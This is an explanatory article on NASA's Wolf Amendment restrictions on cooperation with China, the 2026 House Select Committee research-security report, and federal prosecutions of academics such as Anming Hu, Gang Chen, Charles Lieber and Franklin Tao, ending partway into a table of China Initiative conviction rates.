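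NASA complied with the law in this case. Doing so mainly took time and effort, because the agency had to certify an exchange of data that satellite operators customarily share for safety. Scientists working on InSight, an American lander that could measure ground motion on Mars, also wanted details of the Tianwen-1 spacecraft and its timing because they hoped to record the arrival of its lander in May. They said the Wolf Amendment made these details difficult to obtain.

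Steve Jurczyk, NASA's acting head, said the agency had previously received clearance to talk to Chinese organisations about air traffic management and Earth science data. These are practical subjects with a definite scope, like the landing coordinates and the Mars orbits.

### Chinese Moon rocks in American laboratories

Chang'e-5 returned to Earth in 2020 with the first lunar soil and rock in nearly half a century. When China invited foreign scientists to apply for samples in 2023, NASA obtained an exception so that researchers it funded could take part. In a 29 November email to them, quoted by SpaceNews, NASA stressed that the exception covered only Chang'e-5 samples. Lori Glaze, a senior NASA science official, later called it a "limited exemption", according to Leonard David's blog, Inside Outer Space.

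On 24 April 2025 CNSA announced that seven institutions in six countries would receive samples, including two American ones, Brown University and Stony Brook University (Science, 2025). By then, NASA and CNSA had failed to agree on terms for a loan. Timothy Glotch, the geoscientist leading the work at Stony Brook, told David that he could not use any NASA funds as a result, which Moon Monday also reported. Stony Brook paid for his travel and analysis instead, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Stony Brook Researcher Granted Access to Rare Lunar Samples*. Stephen Parman of Brown also told David that he would use no NASA money and would therefore comply with the law.

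NASA had made the certification that the law required. The law did not cause the loan talks to fail, and Stony Brook attributes their failure only to "unresolved issues". After the talks failed, NASA's funding ban applied again. This looks like a sound reading of the clause, because the exception had covered a planned arrangement between the agencies, and a loan from CNSA directly to an American university is clearly bilateral.

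The ban applied only to NASA's money, so it did not stop the research, but it gave an advantage to scientists whose universities could afford to pay for it. *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners* later described Glotch as the only American planetary scientist to have received a sample, and noted that government bodies in other countries were paying for the analysis.

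Chinese officials blame the American law for the lack of cooperation. KTVZ's *NASA administrator weighs in on China's historic lunar far side samples* reports that in June 2024, after Chang'e-6 brought back the first samples from the Moon's far side, CNSA's vice chair Bian Zhigang called laws such as the Wolf Amendment the "root cause" of the obstacles. His explanation leaves out the exception that NASA had already secured for Chang'e-5. But access is unequal, since Chinese researchers cannot borrow NASA's Moon samples. The clause would allow NASA to certify such a loan if it found that the samples posed no security risk.

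### Chinese nationals with visas

In September 2025 NASA restricted Chinese citizens' access to its facilities and computer networks, even if they held valid American visas. The Wolf Amendment did not require this, since a Chinese student or contractor living in the United States is not an official visitor from China. In his 2013 letter Wolf had described any restriction on Chinese nationals at NASA's centres as "entirely an agency policy".

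NASA can decide who enters its buildings without relying on the Wolf Amendment, so its 2025 exclusion of Chinese nationals is not unlawful just because it goes further than the amendment. Repealing the amendment would not by itself let them back in. Headquarters had disowned the exclusion at Ames in 2013, but the 2025 exclusion was its own policy.

NASA has also become stricter with grantees. By June 2026 it had told some of them that papers written with researchers in China might break its rules, according to Rock-Torcivia. Kristin West, a research-compliance specialist, said that NASA had raised the possibility of suits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss, plus penalties, from those who obtain federal money by false claims. Northwestern University was advising its researchers to keep people of any nationality out of NASA-funded work if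 they had connections to a Chinese institution.

NASA denied adopting a new interpretation and said it had applied the restriction consistently since 2011. It also said that in autumn 2025 it had set up a research security programme with "active monitoring". The wording of the rule may well have stayed the same while the chance of being caught breaking it rose sharply.

### What the Select Committee counted

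On 14 May 2026 the House Select Committee on China published *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, a study of how NASA had enforced the Wolf Amendment. The committee's staff searched Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, for papers that named NASA in their funding acknowledgements and whose authors came only from American and Chinese institutions. They checked each paper's authors by hand. They kept papers that cited a NASA award number or stated that NASA had funded the research, and discarded those that only used NASA data. They also left out papers with very long author lists, because being listed with hundreds of other people doesn't reliably show that an author worked with any one of them.

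The analysis covered about ten years and identified more than 2,000 papers. The committee acknowledges in a footnote that NASA did not directly fund all of them, since some relied on its open data. It claims only that "hundreds" were actual or potential violations, so the 2,000 figure does not measure how often researchers broke the rule.

NASA reported fewer than 50 Wolf certifications to date, which the committee found hard to reconcile with these hundreds of papers. It suspected that many activities had gone ahead without the required certification. But strict application of the rule would also produce very few certifications, because grantees who knew that NASA could not fund bilateral work would have had little reason to request one. The low number is evidence of a failure of enforcement only if the papers themselves broke the rule.

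A database of papers cannot show whether joint work was done under a NASA grant. The committee argues that when a paper acknowledges NASA funding and lists only American and Chinese institutions, there is a "strong presumption" that it was. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises universities, describes two situations in which the presumption would be wrong. A postdoc might do all the research in the United States, take a job in China before publication and list both affiliations on the paper. Or a professor might spend half her time on a NASA project and the other half on unrelated work with a Chinese partner, paid for by someone else. The committee replies that if the work fell outside the grant, the acknowledgement was inaccurate, which is itself a problem. That may be so, but an inaccurate acknowledgement is a different offence from spending NASA's money on work with China.

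Some of the committee's examples are harder to excuse. A 2026 paper on satellite imagery had authors at NASA headquarters, the University of Washington and the University of Hong Kong, and its contributions statement credited the Hong Kong author with software, analysis and part of the writing. A 2025 paper on decision-making algorithms, which NASA supported through a grant for research on autonomous cargo aircraft, included an author from Beihang University in Beijing. Beihang has been on the *Entity List*, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send controlled items, since 2001.

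The committee itself accepts that other cases are ambiguous:

- Two postdocs at Texas A&M University listed both that university and a Chinese institution on a paper funded by NASA. They may have been working entirely in Texas, and their Chinese affiliations could have been real posts or leftovers from earlier ones.
- An American university published with the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, a joint venture with a British university that operates in China under Chinese law.
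- A paper by authors at Purdue and a Chinese defence university credited a NASA programme without an award number, so nobody outside can tell whether NASA paid for the joint work.
- Authors in Houston and at a Chinese military radar laboratory used satellite data from Japan. The data were public, and the committee doubts that using them made the work multilateral.

NASA's test counts the countries involved, while the committee wants to look at who actually did the research together.

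### Allegations against Arizona State and Stanford

The Select Committee's most serious allegations concern a grant to Arizona State University, which passed part of the work to Stanford. In February 2026 the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, and Senator Charles Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI about a 2024 paper connected with the grant. The paper acknowledged NASA funding, had only Stanford and Chinese co-authors, and credited computing resources at a Chinese university, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*.

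The committee alleges that both universities repeatedly certified that the project involved no collaboration with China. It also alleges that a Stanford professor on the project failed to disclose a position at a research centre belonging to China's main nuclear weapons complex. The committee says NASA reviewed the grant after receiving the letter and concluded that several certifications appeared to be false.

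The committee has asked NASA's inspector general to investigate, and its claims remain allegations. Part of its evidence for the professor's position is a Chinese web page that listed an email address for her at the centre. From this the committee infers that she "at one point was—or still is" affiliated there. It also calls her principal investigator in one passage and co-principal investigator in another, so her responsibilities under the grant are unclear. Even if the certifications were wrong, the university officials who signed them may not have known, because they rely on what researchers tell them.

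### Weak enforcement or an unclear rule

The committee mostly blames weak enforcement. It says NASA made clear in published answers, available since at least March 2013, that a paper written only by American and Chinese institutions was bilateral. But NASA did not systematically monitor grants after awarding them, and programme managers do not seem to have examined the publications grantees reported. In the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026), Moolenaar credited the agency with cooperating and taking "concrete steps" to improve.

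The same evidence can support a complaint that the rule itself is unclear. Ropes & Gray points out that the committee calls NASA's guidance clear but lists grey areas that NASA should clarify. The firm also found that NASA's guidebook for applicants did not expressly count universities as Chinese entities until February 2021, and part of the committee's search covers earlier years. Researchers might misread the rule, since even Wolf, who wrote it, made a mistake about it. His foreword to the report describes the FBI as certifying that an activity is safe, but the clause gives that task to NASA and OSTP.

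Confusion could plausibly explain the dual affiliations and the joint-venture campus. It is a much less convincing explanation for a recent paper from one American and one Chinese university that cites a NASA award, because NASA had addressed that situation directly. If the grant did pay for the joint work, the better explanation is that nobody checked.

To address both problems, the committee recommends guidance on the grey areas, an award number in every NASA-funded paper and training for programme managers who review publications. It also wants NASA's inspector general and the Justice Department to form a task force, and NASA to consider barring repeat offenders from federal awards for at least a year. A proposed national centre would take over research security from the funding agencies and charge a fee of 0.1 to 0.4 per cent on federal research awards.

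In its most far-reaching proposal, the committee supports the SIRA Act, which Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced on the day the report came out. The bill would bar anyone working under a federal research award from conducting research with organisations on government restriction lists, or with people affiliated with them. The committee wants the ban to cover multilateral projects too, so a paper with Beihang would no longer be acceptable just because it also had a co-author in Munich.

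### Should Congress keep it?

Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes an event where Dean Cheng and Dan Hart argued over the rule's future, almost 15 years after it passed. Cheng, of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, wanted to keep it. Supporters of cooperation often cite American space projects with the Soviet Union, but he argued that China values transparency less than the Soviets did. He also asked how Americans could work safely with a partner that might hack their laptops and phones, and said that the Chinese military is involved even in civil space projects and in research at prominent universities.

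Hart, of the Atlantic Council, wanted Congress to repeal the Wolf Amendment. He called it redundant because the United States already controls exports of sensitive technology, and out of touch because companies such as Apple, Tesla and Nvidia work with China. He thought modest scientific projects could open diplomatic conversations, but in his view the amendment prevents this by requiring a major policy change before the two sides can start even a modest project.

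China's silence about Tianwen-1's orbit at Mars is the kind of secrecy Cheng had in mind, but direct talks ended it. Those talks also show that Hart overstates the obstacle to small projects, since NASA arranged them without any change of policy. He is more convincing about the difficulty of building on such projects, because each further step needs its own certification.

Export controls do not make the amendment wholly redundant, either, because they restrict particular technologies, while the amendment also covers open research that export rules would not restrict. But the exemption for multilateral work weakens whatever security that extra coverage provides, since Cheng's concern about the Chinese military applies equally to multilateral projects. A rule designed around his concern would depend more on the Chinese partner and the technology involved, as the SIRA Act partly does, and less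 on how many countries take part.

China planned its own space station long before the amendment, so the dates do not support another common argument against the law, that excluding China led it to build one. China approved a human spaceflight programme, with a space station as its final stage, in September 1992. This was almost 19 years before Wolf's rider and more than five years before the partners in the International Space Station signed their 1998 agreement. China launched its first small orbital laboratory, Tiangong-1, in September 2011, five months after the rider became law, so engineers must have started work on it well before the rider. The core module of the permanent station followed in April 2021. The amendment may have given China less reason to seek a place on the international station, but the United States had kept China out even before 2011.

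Repeal looks unlikely for now. Payload found no sign that Congress was debating it and reported that the leaders of both chambers' space committees supported the amendment.

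## How prosecutors turned undisclosed Chinese ties into criminal charges

The Wolf Amendment carries no criminal penalty, and joining a Chinese talent programme was not a crime, so prosecutors needed other laws to charge professors over ties to China. They charged very few academics with spying, and most cases involved wire fraud, false statements or tax offences because the academic had not reported a post or a payment.

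To convict a professor who signed a contract with a Chinese university and left it off a form, the government must prove more than the omission. In the cases of Anming Hu, Gang Chen and Franklin Tao, the other elements were much harder to prove.

### From a tip to an indictment

The case against Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, began with a quarrel over authorship. According to the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), the appeal ruling that ended the case, a visiting scholar threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later posed as other people to make further accusations. The FBI opened an espionage investigation and found no espionage, but it learned that Tao might have accepted a second full-time professorship, at Fuzhou University in China, and hidden it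 from Kansas.

The investigation of Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, took a similar turn, according to *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021). FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku opened it after receiving information that Hu belonged to Thousand Talents, a Chinese talent programme. Hu denied this in an April 2018 interview, and Sadiku believed him. But Hu also mentioned his NASA grants, and Sadiku, who knew little about such grants, had to read up on them. He kept investigating until at least late 2019, and prosecutors eventually charged Hu with deceiving NASA about the Wolf Amendment.

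In both cases the evidence came from comparing what the scientist had told different institutions. Investigators collected Chinese employment contracts, university disclosure forms and grant proposals. They found a 2016 CV on Hu's computer that listed a post at Beijing University of Technology since 2013. The CV in his Tennessee hiring file did not mention the post.

Investigators can make such comparisons without an informant. Some of Hu's published papers listed both of his affiliations, so a database search like the House Select Committee's could have revealed the connection. But such a search produces only a lead, because it does not show what the author told the funder or what the funder had asked.

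### What each charge requires

Wire fraud is the most serious of the usual charges, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. It involves devising a scheme to obtain money or property through false pretences and using interstate electronic communications to carry it out. Prosecutors can charge each communication as a separate count. Hu's three counts concerned one $5,000 invoice and two emails containing grant agreements.

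The false statement charge comes from section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to lie in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, whether or not the defendant was trying to obtain money. The statement need not be made directly to the agency or by the defendant. Prosecutors charged Hu with *causing* false statements because university accountants who knew nothing of his Beijing post had certified that the invoices complied with the terms of the grant.

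Both charges require *materiality*, meaning the false statement must be capable of influencing the decision it was made to affect. The test is objective, so a lie can be material even if it didn't affect the decision and no official believed or read it.

Both also depend on what the defendant knew. The Ninth Circuit's *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*, a model jury instruction for the western states, requires proof that the defendant knew the statement was untrue and the conduct was unlawful. A professor who gives a wrong answer because they honestly misunderstand the question therefore has a defence.

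Tax charges avoid most of these difficulties because they do not depend on grant rules. American taxpayers must report foreign income on their returns and must separately report foreign bank accounts that together held more than $10,000 at any point in the year.

| Charge | What was untrue or missing | State of mind | Materiality | Money or property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | A false pretence or promise | Intent to defraud | Required | Must be an object of the scheme |
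| False statement | A statement in a federal matter | Knowing and wilful | Required, judged by an agency's decision | Not required |
| False tax return | An entry on a return signed under penalty of perjury | Wilful | Required, judged by the return | No unpaid tax required |
| Unreported foreign account | The annual account report | Wilful | No separate test | Accounts above $10,000 in total |

### Anming Hu and the university's assurance letter

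Hu joined the University of Tennessee in November 2013. Under a contract for 2016 to 2018, Beijing University of Technology agreed to pay him about 30,000 yuan (then roughly $4,700) a month, depending on how much he worked there. He had to spend at least two months a year in Beijing. On six disclosure forms between 2013 and 2019, he answered "no" when Tennessee asked whether he had a job elsewhere.

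During those years he worked on two small NASA projects, a $60,000 one through the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and a $50,000 one through a NASA centre in Alabama. In February 2020 prosecutors obtained an indictment with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. They argued that by hiding the Beijing post from the University of Tennessee, he had caused it to falsely assure NASA that it was complying with the Wolf Amendment.

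Hu had disclosed some of his Chinese ties. In January 2016, while preparing his first NASA proposal, he sent his JPL partner, Yoseph Bar-Cohen, a letter from a professor at Beijing University of Technology describing a long collaboration with Hu. Bar-Cohen replied that NASA did not allow such formal collaboration. When Tennessee's grants office told Hu that it needed a "China Assurance", he offered a letter from another collaborator, at a radiation laboratory in Hefei, and asked whether that would do. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that staff at JPL and Tennessee deleted references to Chinese institutions from the application. They missed one, and the final proposal still mentioned Hu's access to the Hefei laboratory.

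The grants office also sent Hu its standard letter and explained that, as the university understood it, the restriction did "not apply to faculty, staff, and students". The letter exempted only faculty at "non-Chinese entities" doing fundamental research. A lawyer might have noticed that Hu's second job in Beijing made it unclear whether he fit the exemption, but an engineer on Tennessee's faculty could easily have concluded that he did. The university's training slides also supported that conclusion.

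NASA had told grant officers in a circular that it counted Chinese universities as Chinese companies. The judge dated the circular to September 2015, while the University of California's *Restrictions on Funding Activities with the People's Republic of China (PRC)* dates it to September 2012. Prosecutors did not show that Hu had seen it. Neither of his NASA agreements mentioned universities, and a NASA investigator testified that he was not sure whether Beijing University of Technology was incorporated under Chinese law.

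Hu went on trial in June 2021. He was the twelfth professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the China Initiative and the first to go to trial, according to *Professor acquittal is China Initiative out of control*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The jury could not agree after deliberating over three days, and Judge Thomas Varlan declared a mistrial. The government said it would retry Hu, but on 9 September Varlan acquitted him of all six charges, which he could do only if no rational jury could have convicted Hu on the evidence.

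Varlan's opinion rests on two grounds. The first, which applied only to wire fraud, was that deceiving someone is not fraud unless the deceiver intends to harm the victim. He borrowed an example from *Takhalov*, a 2016 appeals court decision, in which a man tells his neighbour that his child is ill so that she will hurry over, then asks her to change a dollar into quarters. He has lied to her, but if the dollar is genuine he has not defrauded her. Varlan thought NASA was in the neighbour's position because it had paid for research and received it, and its own investigator testified that Hu "did not steal money from NASA". Prosecutors replied that NASA had bargained for research by someone who would not cause it to break the law, but Varlan thought Hu's second job affected neither the price nor the quality of the work.

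The second ground, which applied to all six charges, was that the government had not proved that Hu knew the rule covered him. Its best evidence was Bar-Cohen's emails. A jury could infer from them that Hu knew he must not work with a Chinese university *on the NASA project*, but there was no evidence that he had done so. Prosecutors needed to show he knew that merely holding a post in Beijing disqualified him. The timing also weakened their case. Hu first left the post off a Tennessee form in 2013, more than two years before he applied for NASA money, and it is hard to believe that he was already planning to deceive NASA.

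Hu's lawyers had also argued that the Wolf Amendment was too vague to support any prosecution. Varlan rejected that argument because the government did not have to prove that anyone had broken the amendment. The unclear wording still helped Hu as evidence of what he could have understood.

The opinion does not clear Hu of deception, because Varlan assumed, without deciding, that he had intentionally deceived NASA about his Beijing post. Hu's six answers of "no" to his own university are also difficult to explain as carelessness. There was some dispute about whether Tennessee's policy required him to report the post, since its example of a conflict was outside pay above $10,000. Investigators had also overlooked evidence in his favour. His annual reports to the university listed students funded by China, lectures there and papers that gave his Beijing affiliation. Sadiku admitted that he had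 not read all of these reports, and NASA's investigator had not reviewed them.

Before Tennessee signed the second NASA agreement in 2018, its head of research administration had heard that there might be a problem with Hu. She asked the university's lawyers to consult federal agents and was told to go ahead. This also made the fraud theory harder to argue, because two of the three wire fraud counts concerned that agreement.

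### Gang Chen and the Energy Department's answer

Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), never went to trial. Agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors in Boston charged him with two counts of wire fraud, one of filing a false tax return and one of failing to report a foreign bank account. They based the fraud counts on his 2017 application for a Department of Energy grant, which they said left out several advisory and other roles with Chinese institutions.

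Prosecutors also pointed to about $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT answered that the Shenzhen money was for a collaboration between the two universities and was not a payment to Chen. Because MIT itself had signed the agreement, it was weak evidence that Chen was hiding anything.

The case collapsed over materiality, meaning whether any omission could have influenced the Energy Department's funding decision. According to press reports at the time, department officials told prosecutors that the 2017 application had not required Chen to list the roles, which undermined the claim that it was false. The officials reportedly also said that knowing about the roles would not have stopped the department from funding him, which made materiality very difficult to prove.

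On 20 January 2022 Rachael Rollins, the US attorney in Boston, had the charges dismissed. She said her office had received new information about whether the alleged omissions were material and could no longer meet its burden of proof. The dismissal included the tax and bank account counts, though what the Energy Department said had no obvious bearing on them.

Prosecutors could have asked the department about its form before they charged him. Agencies know what they asked applicants and how they used the answers, and prosecutors who don't check with them have to guess at both. The omission may look damning to an investigator who reads the form years later, when officials are much more worried about China.

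### Charles Lieber's answers and his bank account

Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, was in a much weaker position because investigators had questioned him directly. Agents arrested him in January 2020. Prosecutors said he had signed a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology that promised up to $50,000 a month, about $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory.

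In April 2018 investigators from the Defense Department, which funded some of Lieber's research, interviewed him. He told them that he had never been asked to take part in the Thousand Talents programme. The National Institutes of Health later asked Harvard about his ties to Wuhan. Prosecutors alleged that Lieber caused Harvard to answer falsely that he had no formal association with the Wuhan university after 2012 and had never belonged to the programme. They based the false statement charges on these two episodes.

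The other four charges were two counts of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a Chinese bank account. Lieber had received part of his Wuhan salary in that account and part in cash. After his arrest, he discussed the cash and the account with FBI agents in a recorded interview, and the jury saw parts of it.

In December 2021 the jury convicted him on all six counts after deliberating for less than three hours. A judge later sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody and six months of home confinement, and ordered him to pay a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution to the tax authorities.

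Juries do not give reasons, but the prosecution of Lieber had clear advantages over those that failed. Jurors could decide whether his answers were false without interpreting an ambiguous policy. The agencies were conducting inquiries when he gave those answers, and what he said about his role in Wuhan could plainly affect what they did next. The tax charges required no evidence about science funding. His case also shows that a conviction need not indicate espionage, since prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China and did not need to show that he had.

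### Franklin Tao's ten counts

Prosecutors charged Tao with seven counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They argued that by concealing his ties to Fuzhou University, he had defrauded the University of Kansas of his salary, and the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) of their grants.

Tao's prosecutors had much better evidence of concealment than Hu's did. In 2018 China's education ministry named Tao a Changjiang Scholar, a prestigious award under a talent programme, and Fuzhou University sent him a draft contract for five years of full-time work. Tao asked a colleague at another university whether he could go part-time at the University of Kansas, and admitted that saying nothing would be a problem "if this thing were ever looked into". He asked a Kansas colleague the same question but said that the offer came from a German university. Both colleagues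 told him, in effect, to speak to Kansas.

Franklin Tao recruited researchers for a laboratory in Fuzhou and arranged a semester free of teaching. In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of his annual University of Kansas form blank, and from December until his arrest in August 2019 he spent most of his time in China. But the government produced no direct evidence that he and Fuzhou University ever completed a contract.

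Prosecutors dropped one wire fraud count and one false statement count before Tao's trial in March 2022, where they called more than 30 witnesses over nearly two weeks. The jury convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, and acquitted him on the other four. The trial judge then threw out the three fraud convictions because prosecutors had not proved a scheme to deprive Kansas or the agencies of money or property. The government appealed but later withdrew the appeal. For the remaining conviction, which concerned the September 2018 form, the judge sentenced Tao to time served and two years of supervised release.

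On 11 July 2024, an appeals court in Denver voted two to one to overturn the last conviction (Raymond, 2024, *Kansas researcher wins reversal of conviction in Trump-era China probe*, Reuters). Judge Nancy Moritz, writing for the majority, assumed that the form was false and asked which agency decision it could have influenced.

The Tenth Circuit majority found no funding decision that Tao's form could have influenced. The University of Kansas had sent a proposal for his research to the NSF in October 2017 and another to the Energy Department that December. Both agencies had approved the money before he filled in the form, and Kansas never applied for more. The form was an internal document that the university did not send to agencies, but the majority's decision did not depend on that. Even if officials had read it, they had no proposal before them to approve or reject.

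As a fallback, prosecutors argued that the blank form kept Kansas from managing Tao's conflicts of interest on the NSF's behalf. Moritz replied that they still had not identified a decision by the NSF. In any case, the NSF's policy covered only financial interests above $10,000 that the funded research might affect, and the government had not shown that Tao had one. The Energy Department had no such policy.

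The government also pointed out that both agencies had suspended Tao's grants. But the agencies did so only after his indictment, and Moritz wrote that prosecutors cannot "manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime".

Judge Mary Briscoe dissented, arguing that the agencies would obviously want to know whether a scientist they were paying had committed to full-time work elsewhere. She also cited an earlier ruling by the same court that a lie can be material even when the official has already made up her mind. Moritz answered that in the earlier case a decision on a veteran's benefits was still pending, whatever the official privately thought.

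Briscoe's view fits the everyday meaning of "material" better, since Tao's absence could well have mattered to ongoing research. The majority's view is safer for a criminal statute, because without an actual decision to examine, a jury has to guess what an agency might have done, and any false entry on a university form could become a federal crime.

The ruling has limits. Moritz noted that the trial record contained no evidence that either agency required Kansas to report the Fuzhou post during the grants, so prosecutors in a later case could supply evidence of such a requirement and of a decision that depended on it. Her ruling also binds only the federal courts in Kansas and neighbouring states, although she cited decisions from New York and Philadelphia that similarly require an actual decision. The Ninth Circuit instruction covers statements that could influence an agency's "decisions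 or activities", and a prosecutor in California might argue that supervising a grant is an activity.

### Ciminelli, Kousisis and the agency that got its research

Hu was acquitted of the fraud charges partly because NASA received the work it had paid for. Appeals courts disagreed on whether that was a defence, and two Supreme Court rulings have since changed the law on that question.

The first came from a bidding scandal in New York. Louis Ciminelli's construction company won a $750 million project in Buffalo after he and two others wrote the selection criteria to favor it. Prosecutors relied on the *right to control* theory, under which a person commits fraud by depriving a victim of information it needs to decide how to use its assets. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this theory in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), holding that the fraud statutes protect traditional forms of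 property, which do not include such information.

In a grant case, prosecutors therefore cannot claim that the defendant stole the agency's chance to make an informed choice. That argument had been attractive when the research was good, because the lack of information was the only loss anyone could point to.

Two years later the Court let prosecutors reach a similar result another way. Stamatios Kousisis helped run a company that won contracts to repaint a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required it to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, broadly one owned by women or minorities. Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from such a firm, but the firm only passed along invoices for a small fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. Kousisis argued that Pennsylvania had lost nothing.

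In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose opinion six other justices joined in full, wrote that someone who uses a material lie to obtain a contract, and with it the victim's money, can be guilty of wire fraud even without seeking to cause an economic loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that victims of such schemes are injured by spending their money in reliance on lies.

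The two rulings are compatible because prosecutors in Ciminelli said that the victim had lost information, while those in Kousisis said that it had handed over money. A prosecutor in a grant case must now take the Kousisis approach and show that one aim of the lie was to obtain the grant.

This removes the first ground of Hu's acquittal. Barrett listed *Takhalov*, the source of the story about the neighbour and the quarters, among the decisions on the losing side. Prosecutors had argued that NASA wanted research from an eligible scientist, which resembles the successful argument against Kousisis that Pennsylvania wanted painting done with supplies from an eligible firm. The grant money went to the University of Tennessee instead of Hu, but that makes little difference because Kousisis's profits also went to his company instead of to him.

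After *Kousisis*, prosecutors must still prove that a scientist knew the rule covered him, so Varlan would probably have acquitted Hu on the second ground even if that ruling had come first. Hu's acquittal is final. Prosecutors must also still prove that money was an aim of the scheme, not an incidental result, and a professor who first concealed a post for reasons unrelated to any grant can rely on that requirement.

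### Would a Chinese post be material?

With the no-loss defence gone, future fraud cases are likely to depend on materiality. The Supreme Court did not decide which test applies, because Kousisis had not contested materiality. Kousisis favoured the traditional test, under which a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the liar knew that the victim would. The government proposed a stricter test, under which the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. The stricter test may make grant cases harder for the government to prove, because the essence of the bargain in those cases is usually the research.

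Justice Clarence Thomas, writing only for himself, doubted that the promise about suppliers was material. It had no effect on the repairs, and the contracts let Pennsylvania terminate over a breach but did not require it to withhold payment. He added that if a victim knows of violations and keeps paying, the rule probably does not matter much to it, and that the same might be true if violations are well known and widespread.

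A defence lawyer could use most of this against a charge based on the Wolf Amendment. A second job in Beijing does not necessarily affect the quality of research done in Tennessee, and Hu's second NASA project went ahead after investigators knew of his Chinese ties. Even the Select Committee's finding of hundreds of possible violations could help a defendant, as a sign that NASA had never treated the rule as essential. That last argument is weaker if NASA failed to check the papers, because it would then not have knowingly tolerated the violations.

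Prosecutors would have a strong reply. Pennsylvania could have kept paying after it discovered the breach, but the Wolf Amendment forbids NASA to fund bilateral work with China. A lie that conceals such work hides that the payment is illegal, which would very likely influence a grant officer. The reply is weaker when the scientist, like Hu, held a post in China but did none of the NASA work with anyone there. Officials at Hu's trial mostly testified that they would have consulted a supervisor or a lawyer if they had known about his Beijing post, which suggests they were unsure whether the restriction applied.

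### What prosecutors can still charge

Suppose an engineer at an American university has a paid post in Wuhan and applies for a NASA grant. The university gives her a form like Colorado State's, which asks about posts of any kind in China, and she answers "no". Relying on her answer, the university assures NASA that the project complies, and NASA pays for research that turns out well. This would be a much stronger fraud case than Hu's, because she lied in answer to a plain question to win the grant, and the quality of her work would no longer protect her.

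She would have the best chance of acquittal if the form stated the reason for its question but the university told her, as Tennessee told Hu, that the restriction did not apply to faculty. Prosecutors would then have to prove that she did not believe the university. Universities now have good reason to avoid giving such assurances. The University of California, citing a stricter interpretation of the rule in recent prosecutions, recommends advising applicants for NASA money to disclose all their Chinese ties. Fuller disclosure protects honest applicants but also makes a false answer easier to prosecute.

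Tao's appeal would be her best precedent if she filled in the form only after NASA had made its award and no later decision depended on it. A renewal application could create such a decision, as could an agency rule that required updates and tied further payments to them.

A false answer to an investigator is riskier still. If an agent from NASA's inspector general asked about her Wuhan post and she denied holding it, the government could charge her under section 1001 without proving a scheme to obtain money. It would still have to show that the lie could affect the inquiry, but that is rarely hard when the inquiry is about the post itself. She could decline to answer without committing a crime.

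A NASA-funded scientist with a paid post in Wuhan could face charges over her salary even if she told NASA everything. If she deliberately left the salary off her tax return, or failed to report a Chinese account that she knew she had to report, prosecutors could charge her without mentioning the grant. Telling her university about the post would not satisfy either duty, because the tax return goes to the Internal Revenue Service and the account report goes to another Treasury bureau.

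## The China Initiative's results, its end and the attempts to restore it

Hu, Chen, Lieber and Tao were the best-known defendants of the China Initiative, but prosecutors charged about 150 people and companies under it. Most of the others were not professors, and many have never appeared in an American court. How one judges the programme depends heavily on which of these defendants one counts.

### How outsiders counted the cases

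In a letter published by Rep. Chu's office (2025), 24 members of Congress complained that the Justice Department had never formally explained what made a prosecution part of the China Initiative or released data on the cases. The department did keep a web page of examples. Two civil rights groups asked the FBI for its records on the programme and appealed after it closed their request, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Organizations Appeal FBI's Refusal to Disclose Government Records*.

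Outsiders therefore had to count the cases. In December 2021, three reporters at MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the university where Chen works, published a database built from the department's announcements, court records and interviews. Two of them explained how they built it in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. The database contained 77 cases, and 148 of the defendants were individuals. Later scholarship, including Yu (2024), *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, has adopted the figure of 148.

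In November 2021, two days after the reporters sent questions to the Justice Department, it removed 39 defendants from its China Initiative web page. Prosecutions of some of them had failed. A count based only on the revised page would have been smaller and would have made the prosecutors look more successful.

Sessions had launched the programme with a speech about trade secrets, but only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for anybody's benefit, including a rival American company's. It also creates a separate offence of economic espionage, for which prosecutors must show that the thief meant the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would.

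Another 23 cases concerned what the reporters called research integrity, which usually meant that an academic had left a Chinese post or payment off a form. Cases of this kind rose from none in 2018 to 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020. Other defendants faced charges such as hacking, illegal exports or acting as an unregistered agent of China.

### Four conviction rates from one database

By December 2021, 40 of the 148 people charged under the China Initiative had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, 13 had seen their cases end without a conviction, and 95 still faced charges. Of those 95, 71 were beyond the reach of American courts because nobody knew where they were or the United States could not extradite them. Critics of the programme often point out that only about a quarter of the defendants were convicted, but that figure counts everyone charged, including those whose cases were still pending.

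| Who is counted (December 2021) | Convicted | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
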